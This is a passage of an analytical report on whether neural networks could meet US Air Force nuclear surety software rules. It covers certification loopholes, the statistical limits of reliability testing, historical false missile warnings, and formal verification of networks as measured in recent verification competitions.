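regions. Within each region the score follows one linear formula, and the formula generally changes from region to region. The US Air Force also recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. Fuzzing would reach far more of the regions than a coverage test does, but testers would still be sampling.

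Suppose a hand-written check rejected any position where the two sources differed by more than 500 metres. A tester could try differences just below and just above the limit, read the line of code, and be confident about how the check would handle every other difference. The network, however, may accept or reject two positions alike and still give the opposite result for a position between them.

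### Auditing, tracing and "nothing else"

Some of the rules that a neural network would struggle to meet leave room for argument. The US Air Force says that source code "should" be intelligible, but it uses "shall" for binding requirements. The rule covers auto-generated code as well as code that people write, and weights are close to being auto-generated code. A developer who kept the weights in a separate file could still argue that they were software but not source code.

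The rule on breaking software down by function is mandatory (a "shall"). A developer could still argue that the network is one small component with one job, so it needs no further division. The same argument works for tracing, because the US Air Force says that the lowest unit is typically a single function or procedure, and the whole network fits inside one. This is a reasonable reading of the text for a network with 513 weights, but it would defeat the purpose of the rules for one with millions, because a single "function" could then contain almost any amount of behaviour.

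Tracing is also difficult at the requirements stage, before anyone looks at the code. The NSCCA team needs testable requirements, but the engineers in the example chose a network because they couldn't specify how much disagreement was normal in each place. They can require the network to reject a list of known bad positions and to have a low error rate on recorded flights, but neither requirement defines the right answer for a position that nobody has recorded. If they could write a complete requirement, they could probably program it directly without a network.

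The most serious obstacle is showing that the system does "nothing else". The US Air Force accepts exhaustive testing as a solution in one case. Its rules forbid wear-levelling (moving data around to spread the wear on a memory chip) in memory that holds data that can directly affect software for Critical Signals, unless testers try every possible combination of addresses. If each of the network's six inputs is a 32-bit number, nobody could test every combination of inputs, because there are $2^{192}$, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$.

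The engineers could reduce the number of input combinations by rounding each input to one of 256 values. That leaves $2^{48}$ combinations, about 281 trillion, which a computer evaluating a billion a second would finish in a little over three days. A small enough network is therefore testable in principle. The testers would then know the network's answer to every combination, but they would still need a way to decide which answers were right. Mathematical proof might also be possible for a network this small.

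### Where the weights came from

The checkers can rebuild the network's C code and copy in the weights, and the result will match the program the developers delivered. But the decisions that shaped the network's behaviour were made earlier, during training.

To check that stage, the NSCCA team would need the recorded flights, the training program and all its settings. Even then, a second training run may produce different weights, because training usually starts from random numbers and small differences can grow. The developers could make the run repeatable by fixing the random numbers and controlling the hardware. Repeating it would show that the delivered weights came from the stated data, though not that the data were right.

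The rules also protect the compiler more carefully than the training program, through precautions such as blind buys. The US Air Force doesn't require certification for compilers or test software, but it says tools used with nuclear software should be mature and come from a reputable supplier. A training program isn't a compiler in the ordinary sense, and the Air Force doesn't mention training programs or training data. The Safety Center could reasonably extend the precautions to both, and it would have to for the search for sabotage to give much assurance.

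### Could a deviation let the network through?

A program manager who cannot meet a rule can ask for a deviation. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the instruction that sits above the software manual, makes this a demanding process.

The manager describes which rules the design conflicts with, the effect on surety, and the measures that would compensate. The major command that will use the system, such as Global Strike Command, says whether it supports the request. The Safety Center then tells the manager to comply, to obtain a deviation, or to start changing the system or the documents. Under the last option, it could respond to a proposed neural network by calling for new rules.

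If the manager relies on an alternative safeguard, the Department of the Air Force requires a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment combines the chance of an adverse nuclear event over the system's lifetime, on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion, with the event's severity, from damage to a weapon up to a full-scale nuclear detonation. The usual risk categories of low, medium, serious and high were not enough for such outcomes, so the department added "very high", "extreme" and "existential". With the safeguard in place, the total risk must be no worse than "high".

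The Department of the Air Force requires no additional risk assessment for a design that fully complies, because it treats compliance as rigorous enough. This makes sense for ordinary code, where following the rules removes many ways of going wrong. It works oddly for a neural network, because a developer who persuaded the Safety Center that the network met the letter of every rule would avoid the assessment, while one who admitted that it broke a rule would have to estimate the danger. In either case, the surrounding equipment would still have to meet the numerical limits on accidental prearming, launch and release.

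Somebody would have to estimate how often the navigation network would wrongly accept a position. The engineers could make this easier by adding a fixed limit after the network, so that the system rejected any disagreement above 500 metres regardless of the network's output. The risk assessment could then rely on the fixed limit, and the network could only make the check stricter.

The US Air Force already describes a similar way to reduce the burden of proof. Designers can put a small device between the main processor and a critical function to monitor a regular "keep alive" message and switch the function off if the message stops. This device would detect a crashed program but not a network that kept running and gave wrong answers, so the safeguard in the example has to check the position itself.

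Deviations seem an unlikely way to get AI into weapon control software. The process requires a written request and a number that is hard to justify for a neural network. It also involves the Safety Center, which can refuse or withdraw certification if a commander approves a deviation without its support. The limits on duration are weaker, because the Department of the Air Force allows permanent deviations where fixing the problem is not feasible or not worth the cost. The major command reviews these every year, but the reviewers would have to notice that the network was now operating in conditions absent from its training data.

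### Where the rules stop

Software that falls outside the rules needs no deviation. The Department of the Air Force requires nuclear safety design certification for hardware and software that connects directly to a nuclear weapon or a critical component, or that directly controls a critical function. It also requires certification for anything whose failure could hinder an operator in monitoring a weapon or making it safe. The weapons branch of the Safety Center decides unclear cases. Almost everything these criteria cover is physically or electrically close to a weapon.

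The checking a maintenance model needs depends largely on where it is used. A model that predicts part failures from repair records has no connection to a weapon and is probably outside the rules. If engineers build the same model into equipment that tests a critical component before installation, the US Air Force calls for an NSATE, the middle level of checking.

There may be a loophole even there. The US Air Force does not ask for a new NSATE when an update to test equipment changes only constants that affect the limits of a test, such as the highest acceptable voltage. Retraining a network also changes only constants, its weights, but it can alter every answer the network gives. Weights do much more than set limits, so the exemption should not cover retraining, but the wording leaves room to argue that it does.

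The rules for targeting data have a similar boundary. Components that carry these data inside an aircraft or missile need an NSATE, and the US Air Force treats protecting the data as part of Navigation Validation. Aircraft mission planning software is exempt. If an AI planning tool suggested the wrong coordinates and the operator typed them in, the certified software would protect those coordinates from corruption.

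Neuman's proposed routing tool for launch orders is harder to classify under these rules, because it would handle an order before the order reached a weapon system. The US Air Force's hardware manual has a section on command and control communications for ground-launched missiles, so the rules cover some communications. It seems unclear whether the Safety Center would apply them to a routing tool for the wider network.

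### Warning, attack assessment and decision support

Separate safety rules under the surety instruction cover bombers, NATO strike fighters, land-based missiles, nuclear airlift, weapon storage and the airborne launch control system. The Department of the Air Force lists no publication in this family with a title about warning sensors, attack assessment or advice to decision-makers, and the hardware manual has no chapter on them. The department's policy directive on surety gives its Chief of Safety oversight of the nuclear weapons and weapon systems in its custody, categories that do not include early-warning satellites.

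The Pentagon presumably has standards for warning systems, and some of the rules for nuclear command and control are secret. The US Air Force, for example, cites a Pentagon instruction on communications security for nuclear command and control whose number, S-5200.16, marks it as secret. The Air Force's own surety rules do not hold decision support to a test as strict as an NSCCA, and whether any other public standard does is an open question.

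Later editions may also differ. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications website still carried the software manual with its August 2022 changes. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), a version of the main instruction with a supplement for Europe, still used the instruction's April 2022 text after an update in March 2024. The current text of the hardware manual is less certain, because the US Air Force amended it in September 2023 with a memorandum that could last no more than a year. Those changes have either gone into a newer edition or lapsed.

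### Do the rules keep AI out of the most dangerous place?

The rules mostly exclude neural networks from software that controls the weapon itself. Even the navigation network, which is about as favourable an example as one could choose, has trouble with the requirement to do "nothing else". A commercial language model would fail sooner. The US Air Force does not let developers use commercial software unless they have the source code and have reviewed it to the level certification requires. It also keeps general-purpose computers out of components that affect Critical Signals, and it rejects just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates some of its machine instructions while it runs.

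But this protection is a by-product of rules about code, and it depends on the Safety Center reading them strictly. A small network with a fixed limit on its output might well pass, and perhaps it should, since the limit would contain its errors. Explicit requirements for training data and weights would be safer than leaving a developer and a reviewer to argue over whether 64 units count as one function.

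Weapon control software is also probably not the most dangerous place for AI. If a program wrongly issued a prearm command, other barriers would remain, including the authorisation device and the separate step of launch or release. But a mistaken attack assessment could lead a president to give a genuine order, and every certified component that carried it out would be working correctly. The uses of AI that officials have discussed most openly, such as analysing intelligence and preparing options for a commander, come before an order is given.

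The Safety Center might try to bring a warning system under its authority as an unclear case, but it would have few requirements to test it against. The second surety standard permits a launch that competent authority directs, and a president who has received a false warning is still the competent authority. An NSCCA team could trace every Critical Signal back to the president's decision, but no requirement would give it grounds to check whether the warning was true.

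## How much can testing prove about a learning system?

Testers who cannot interpret a neural network's weights can still run the network and count its mistakes. But even the best result, a long test with no mistakes, supports only a limited claim, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails on a single trial. If the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as real use, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject any value of $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. They can therefore reject every $p$ for which

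$$(1-p)^n < 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So after $n$ failure-free trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99 per cent confidence.

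| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials needed (95% confidence) | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If the system fails once during testing, supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials with no other failures, up from about 3 million with no failures at all.

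"95 per cent confidence" means that a system too unreliable to meet the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. Neural networks are easy to retrain, so a developer who trained and tested 20 of them, each just short of the target, could expect one to pass.

### The 1993 arguments

Two 1993 papers on conventional software used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody can show very high reliability by testing. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, who listed nuclear-warhead arming among the applications that worried them. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

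Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd.

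The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Testers would therefore have to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

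Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 16 days. Some nuclear decision-support tools might be used this rarely. However, slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Testers must also know the right answer for every test, which is the main difficulty when the system assesses whether a country is under attack.

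Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no other evidence should expect after a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer can be more confident only by bringing in strong beliefs from outside the test. To use 1,000 hours of testing to support an expected life of a million hours, she would essentially have to believe that figure before the test began.

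Computers have become much faster since then. A thousand machines, each running a thousand trials a second, would complete three billion trials in 50 minutes, so for a small neural network the 95 years in the table are no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible, and they reject the fixed numerical ceilings that others had read into their work. But they point out that other doubts then limit what the tests can prove, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

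### Doubting a clean record

Some later research uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is no greater than one in 1,000. Infinitely many probability distributions fit that belief. She works out the lowest confidence that any of them would give her after the test, and claims only that.

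Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied this method to an assessor who gives a 5 per cent chance that successes come in clusters. As failure-free tests accumulate, her confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run can also mean that the tests were easy or that the testers missed errors. If clustering is perfect, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has a chance of almost 0.9999 of passing a test of any length.

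A million consecutive images of the same quiet ocean give a satellite classifier something closer to one trial than to a million. But the fall to zero is a worst case, and the assessor can reduce her doubt by using images from different seasons, regions and satellites.

A different problem is that poor records can make an assessor who is trying to be cautious more optimistic than detailed records would. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a hypothetical monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. After a single failure in one of their scenarios, an assessor who knew which kind had occurred needed about ten trillion further successes to regain her confidence. An assessor whose log recorded only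 "failure" needed about a thousandth as many.

Operators of a missile-warning classifier could record every false alarm, but in peacetime there would be no attacks for it to miss. Even a complete log would therefore contain only one of the two kinds of failure.

Suppliers may prefer to argue that their software is already proven in use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to rely on about 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system's past. The statistics support this only if someone detected every failure in the record and if the distribution of future inputs is the same as that of past ones, "Not merely similar; but identical." A program might work perfectly for years until a new user happens to enter the combination that switches it into maintenance mode. In a real case they cite, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals,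 but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A commercial AI model's record of answering office workers' questions would be very weak evidence of how it would interpret radar data.

### Peacetime tests and wartime inputs

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The zero-failure bound assumes there is no such shift. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much a shift can weaken test evidence, again for self-driving vehicles. In its worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting counted as only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting was easier, with adverse conditions in 9 per cent of scenarios instead of 14. A warning system going from peace to war would be moving to a harder setting.

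A single overall failure rate can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose a classifier is wrong about every image from a nuclear attack and right about everything else. If fewer than one image in a million comes from an attack, its overall failure rate is below one in a million. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that Bayesian assessments of perception systems can let the failure rate vary with the environment.

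Space launches and missile tests produce real plumes, so testers can check whether a classifier detects a single rocket. They have no recordings of hundreds of missiles rising together while decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions disturb the sensors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one attack in 100, they would need data from about 300 real attacks, and the system would have to detect every one.

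Simulation can supply the missing attacks, but only as its builders imagine them. If they misjudge how bright a new missile's plume will be and use the same simulator for training and testing, the classifier will learn the mistake and pass a test that contains it. Running more simulated attacks would reduce statistical uncertainty but wouldn't correct the mistake. Comparing the simulator with real launches would help, but only for the kinds of launch that have already happened.

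An adversary makes the failure probability hard to interpret. A failure rate of one in a billion applies to inputs that arrive by chance. An adversary who finds an input that makes the classifier wrongly report "no launch" can use it every time. Testers can hire people to look for such inputs, but a failed search shows only that those people did not find one with the time and access they had.

Running many copies of a model speeds up testing, but the copies used in service have identical weights and will make the same mistake on the same input. If the Air Force put one model into every bomber, a single flaw could affect the whole fleet on the same day. Training separate models would help less if they learned from the same recordings, because those recordings would leave the same gaps in each.

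### How often would a warning be real?

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose a warning system makes one judgement a minute and raises a false alarm on one judgement in a million. There are about 526,000 minutes in a year, so it raises 0.526 false alarms a year, or about one every two years. Suppose also that a real attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the system never misses one. The share of alarms that are genuine is

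$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.526} \approx 0.00019,$$

or about one in 5,000. A system that is right 999,999 times out of a million on quiet minutes would still be wrong almost every time it reported an attack.

The result depends on the assumed chance of war, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in 100 a year, about one alarm in 54 would be real. A president would have reason to take an alarm more seriously in a severe crisis than in a calm year, so a false alarm would be more dangerous then.

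False alarms would have to be as rare as attacks, one every 10,000 years, for half of all alarms to be genuine. Showing a rate that low in live operation would take 30,000 years without a false alarm, by the zero-failure bound.

A second sensor helps far more than extra testing of the first, provided its errors are independent. If an independent radar confirmed only one in 1,000 of the satellite system's false alarms and always confirmed a real attack, the two would both report a false attack about once in 1,900 years, and about one joint alarm in six would be genuine. If the radar's software had instead learned the same mistakes and confirmed half of the false alarms, joint false alarms would come about every four years, and the second sensor would add very little.

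### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Officers checked data directly from the satellites and radars and found no sign of a launch.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false numbers of incoming missiles into messages to the command posts. The numbers kept changing and differed between posts, and the warning sensors again detected no missiles.

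On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches after it mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm before ground radars could have seen any missiles, partly because he thought a real American attack would not begin with so few missiles. The radars later detected nothing.

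A better classifier might have prevented the 1983 error if its training data had included that angle of sunlight on that kind of cloud, but it would not have helped in 1979 or 1980. In 1979 the data described an attack, so even a flawless classifier would have reported one. In 1980 the fault occurred after the sensing stage. Tests of a classifier alone would miss both problems. In all three cases, people had a source of information that did not share the fault, and in 1983 the first such source was Petrov's judgement.

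### Conventional software and human crews

Defenders of AI can argue that this standard is unfair because conventional software and human crews could not meet it either. They are largely right about testing. The 1993 papers were about hand-written programs, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of showing very high reliability by statistical testing is acknowledged in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions. Nobody has tested a warning officer in three million realistic drills, and an officer's error rate is almost certainly worse than one in a million. Anyone who rejects a neural network solely because testing cannot show a one-in-a-billion failure rate would have to reject the present system too.

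Littlewood and Strigini also point out that human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately reliable robot could still reduce the risk. Similarly, an AI tool that gave warning officers one more reason to doubt an alarm might be useful even with a modest record. The comparison is much weaker for a tool that replaces officers, because two copies of a model will interpret a strange reading the same way, while two officers with different training and experience may disagree. People can also consider things that sensors don't detect, as Petrov did, although they may stop doing so once they learn to trust a machine.

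Engineers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from any one program. In 1993, British guidelines for nuclear power stations did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the target for the main software-based protection system was one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. Multiplying these gives one in ten million, the requirement for the two systems combined. The multiplication assumes the systems fail independently, which is easier to believe when one of them contains no software. Testers can support a claim of one in 1,000 with 3,000 failure-free trials. A learning system with a limited role and an independent backup could meet a target like that, provided the trials resembled real use.

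The reply works less well as a claim that learning systems and conventional software are in the same position. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how aviation gains confidence in software without testing it for thousands of years. Let $p_{nf}$ be the probability that a program contains no serious faults at all, and $q$ the chance that it fails on a given flight if it does contain one. The probability of completing $n$ flights without a failure is

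$$p_{nf} + (1-p_{nf})(1-q)^n.$$

If examining the requirements, design and code gives assessors good reason to put $p_{nf}$ at 0.99, the probability never falls below 0.99, however many flights there are. The second term covers the possibility that the assessors are wrong. Test flights give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for the first few months, that experience supports a larger fleet for the next few, and so on. Rushby and his co-authors presented this as a theory that still needed testing, but it fits how aviation works.

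The first term adds little for a typical neural network. Developers know that a classifier trained on noisy images will make some mistakes, so $p_{nf}$ is close to zero unless the network is small enough to check completely. Without that term, the warning system in the example has a 59 per cent chance of running for a year without a false alarm, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of running for ten years without one.

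Gradual deployment is also less useful for nuclear warning. Years of peacetime service would provide useful evidence about false alarms but none about how the system behaves in an attack, and a government could not expose the system to real nuclear attacks in gradual steps.

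## Can mathematical proof or inspection settle what testing cannot?

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has recorded, while a test covers only the inputs that testers try. A proof therefore doesn't depend on the three billion trials needed to support a one-in-a-billion claim by testing.

In *formal verification* of a neural network, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output has a required property for every input in some region. It may succeed, find an input for which the property fails (a counterexample), or run out of time.

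The navigation network that compares an inertial unit with a radar gives a simple example. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_4$ are the north–south positions, in metres, that the two sources report. Engineers could ask a verifier to prove that, for every input in the area where the weapon might fly,

$$|x_1 - x_4| > 500 \;\Rightarrow\; s \le 0.$$

A proof would mean that the network never accepts a position when the two readings are more than 500 metres apart.

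### Local robustness

Most research has concentrated on a narrower property called local robustness. Take a classifier that gives each possible label $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ and chooses the label with the highest score. Let $x^*$ be a recorded input, such as one satellite image, and let $c$ be the label that the classifier gives it. The classifier is locally robust at $x^*$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

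$$f_c(x) \ge f_i(x) \quad\text{for every label } i \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_k |x_k - x^*_k| \le \varepsilon.$$

In other words, if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no other label can score higher than the original one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use essentially this definition but also allow other measures of the distance between inputs.

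The definition doesn't require $c$ to be the correct label. A classifier that mistakes sunlit cloud for a missile, and keeps making the mistake when the pixels change slightly, is locally robust at that image. Each proof also covers only one recorded image and its close neighbours, so even a thousand proofs leave nearly all possible images uncovered.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to prove such a property is to start with the lowest and highest value of each input and work out the lowest and highest value that each later step could produce. Consider a single unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Let $x_1$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference is smallest when $x_1$ is at its lowest and $x_2$ at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

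$$0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad 1.1 - 0.3 = 0.8.$$

Both numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the output always lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If the output was required to stay below 1, two subtractions are enough to prove that it does for infinitely many inputs.

The bounds are exact in this example because each input appears only once. In a real network, one input feeds many units whose outputs are later combined, and interval arithmetic treats those outputs as if they could vary independently. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, two units both pass it on unchanged, and the next step subtracts one output from the other. The result is always $x - x = 0$. But the verifier records only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range from $0 - 1 = -1$ to $1 - 0 = 1$.

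That range is *sound*, meaning it contains every output that can occur, but it is too loose to prove a true property such as "the output never exceeds 0.5". This looseness can build up over many layers until the bounds are useless.

Splitting the region gives tighter ranges. If the verifier treats $x$ from 0 to 0.5 and $x$ from 0.5 to 1 as separate cases, the same method gives a range of $-0.5$ to 0.5 in each, which is enough for the proof. But splitting each of six inputs into ten pieces produces a million cases, and an image has thousands of inputs. Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split on whether a particular unit is on or off. They also carry formulas through the network, so that two copies of $x$ cancel exactly. Still, no known method is fast on every network, and the work can grow very rapidly with the number of units.

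### ACAS Xu, then and now

The best-known early proofs were about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units in six layers, to choose a turn advisory from five numbers that describe the two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

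The ACAS Xu verification problems are now close to routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A quarter of the properties were therefore false, which is a good reason to run a verifier.

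The navigation network has 513 weights, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, so proving its 500-metre property should be feasible. But the proof would add little, because a fixed limit applied to the network's output would enforce the same rule.

Proof is more valuable for properties that a fixed limit can't enforce. One worry about the navigation network was that it might reject a position but accept another with a larger disagreement in the same place. A verifier could try to prove that increasing the disagreement never turns a rejection into an acceptance. This property compares two runs of the same network, which the format introduced by the competition in 2026 can express. The competition included 50 questions on ACAS Xu networks under the heading "monotonic", the mathematical term for this kind of regularity, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and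 colleagues received no description of these questions from whoever proposed them, so the failures may not matter for flight safety. But they suggest that engineers shouldn't assume a network has learned even simple regularities from its training.

### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams and 16 sets of problems were in the annual competition's main track. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 sets, which contained 3,373 questions about networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

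The table gives the winner's results on a selection of the problems.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simple control system safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
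| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classify photographs with a large older network | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 per cent figure does not estimate how often proof would succeed on a new network, because researchers proposed the problems with this kind of tool in mind, and the main track contained only those that at least half the participants voted for. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. All 18 questions about the largest network were solved, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

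The control systems in the first row are the most relevant to nuclear certification because their properties have to hold across the whole range of possible states, not just near recorded examples. This is much closer to the "nothing else" that an NSCCA has to show. Three tools settled all 12 questions about these control systems. The networks had at most six inputs, the same number as the navigation network.

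The aircraft-part networks resemble the tools that officers want for maintaining NC3 equipment. Engineers can write useful properties for these networks, such as requiring the predicted life of a part to fall within a given range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Seven verification tools settled every question in this set.

Image networks did much worse. No tool proved any robustness property of the traffic-sign networks, and the winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions. The tools also struggled with transformers, the basic design that language models use. The test transformers had been made unusually shallow and narrow to make verification easier, and one standard component had been replaced with one that is easier to verify. The winner still failed to settle 77 of the 200 questions.

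Designers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. In one set of experiments that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2 parts in 255 classified 84 per cent of test photographs correctly, and verifiers could prove the answer stable for 66 per cent. When the designers trained for changes of 8 parts in 255, still a small change in brightness, accuracy fell to 57 per cent and the proven share to 35 per cent. A designer of a warning classifier would have to decide how many extra mistakes on ordinary images to accept in exchange for the stronger guarantee.

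### Can checkers trust the verifier?

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, largely because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these answers were false proofs. False proofs would matter most to someone checking a nuclear system, but the totals don't list them separately.

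False proofs can also go unnoticed. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the overall winner managed 123. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, though it may have been better at this problem. The researchers who built the problem had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. No other tool produced a valid counterexample to ACT's proofs, so the organisers gave it full marks.

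The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The result is impressive, but a two-month-old program largely written by an AI model would hardly count as the kind of mature tool the US Air Force asks for.

A better solution would be for each verifier to write out its full proof so that a separate, much simpler program could check every step. Whoever checks the result would then need to trust only that program. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

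Szász and colleagues also found that a sound proof about a mathematical network need not hold for the software that runs it. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and the rounded total can depend on the order in which it adds. The navigation network would be less affected than most because it does the same sums in the same order every time, but a verifier would still have to model that order and the rounding.

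### The specification problem

The main obstacle to using proof for nuclear warning is that the requirement "recognise a missile attack" cannot be written as a formula about numbers, and faster verifiers will not change this. Local robustness can be written that way because it requires only that the answer stay the same when each pixel changes slightly. Whether a set of bright pixels is an attack, however, depends on what produced them, and the same plume could come from a weapon, a test or a satellite launch.

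Researchers have tried to get around this by using a second network to define the region. In one competition problem, a generator network produces distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier identifies every version correctly. Six tools settled all 72 questions, 64 of them with proofs. Engineers could train a similar generator to produce images of missile plumes seen through different kinds of cloud. A proof would then cover every image the generator could produce, but it would not apply to real plumes that looked different. Testing in a simulator has the same weakness, although a proof, unlike testing, leaves no gaps between the simulated cases.

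The sentence-classification problem has a similar difficulty. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. They turned each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of one sentence. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Verifiers can check this quickly, and it failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a new rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box, and then the proof doesn't cover it.

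Proofs of partial properties would still be useful. Engineers could try to prove that a launch classifier never reports a launch when every pixel is at background brightness, or that making a plume brighter never lowers the launch score. Such proofs would rule out some absurd failures for every input they cover, with more certainty than any amount of testing could provide.

### Inspecting a network's internal workings

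*Interpretability* research tries to explain what the units inside a network do. If it succeeded completely, a checker could read a network much like source code. Researchers have fully worked out how some very small networks do simple arithmetic. In large language models, they have found internal signals that correspond to recognisable ideas, and have changed a model's output by strengthening or weakening those signals.

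An independent checker might examine the launch classifier, find a group of units that respond to plumes, and switch them off. If the classifier then starts to miss launches, that is good evidence that it uses those units to detect them. But the test doesn't rule out another group of units that can also produce the answer "launch", for some different and worse reason. To support a claim that the network does nothing else, the checker would have to explain all of its behaviour.

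An inspector would also need to know how often her method misses a fault. A third party could measure this by giving several teams a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty networks, without telling them which were which. If the teams agreed and caught nearly all the faults, their judgement would deserve some weight, but the measured success rate would apply only to faults like those in the mixture.

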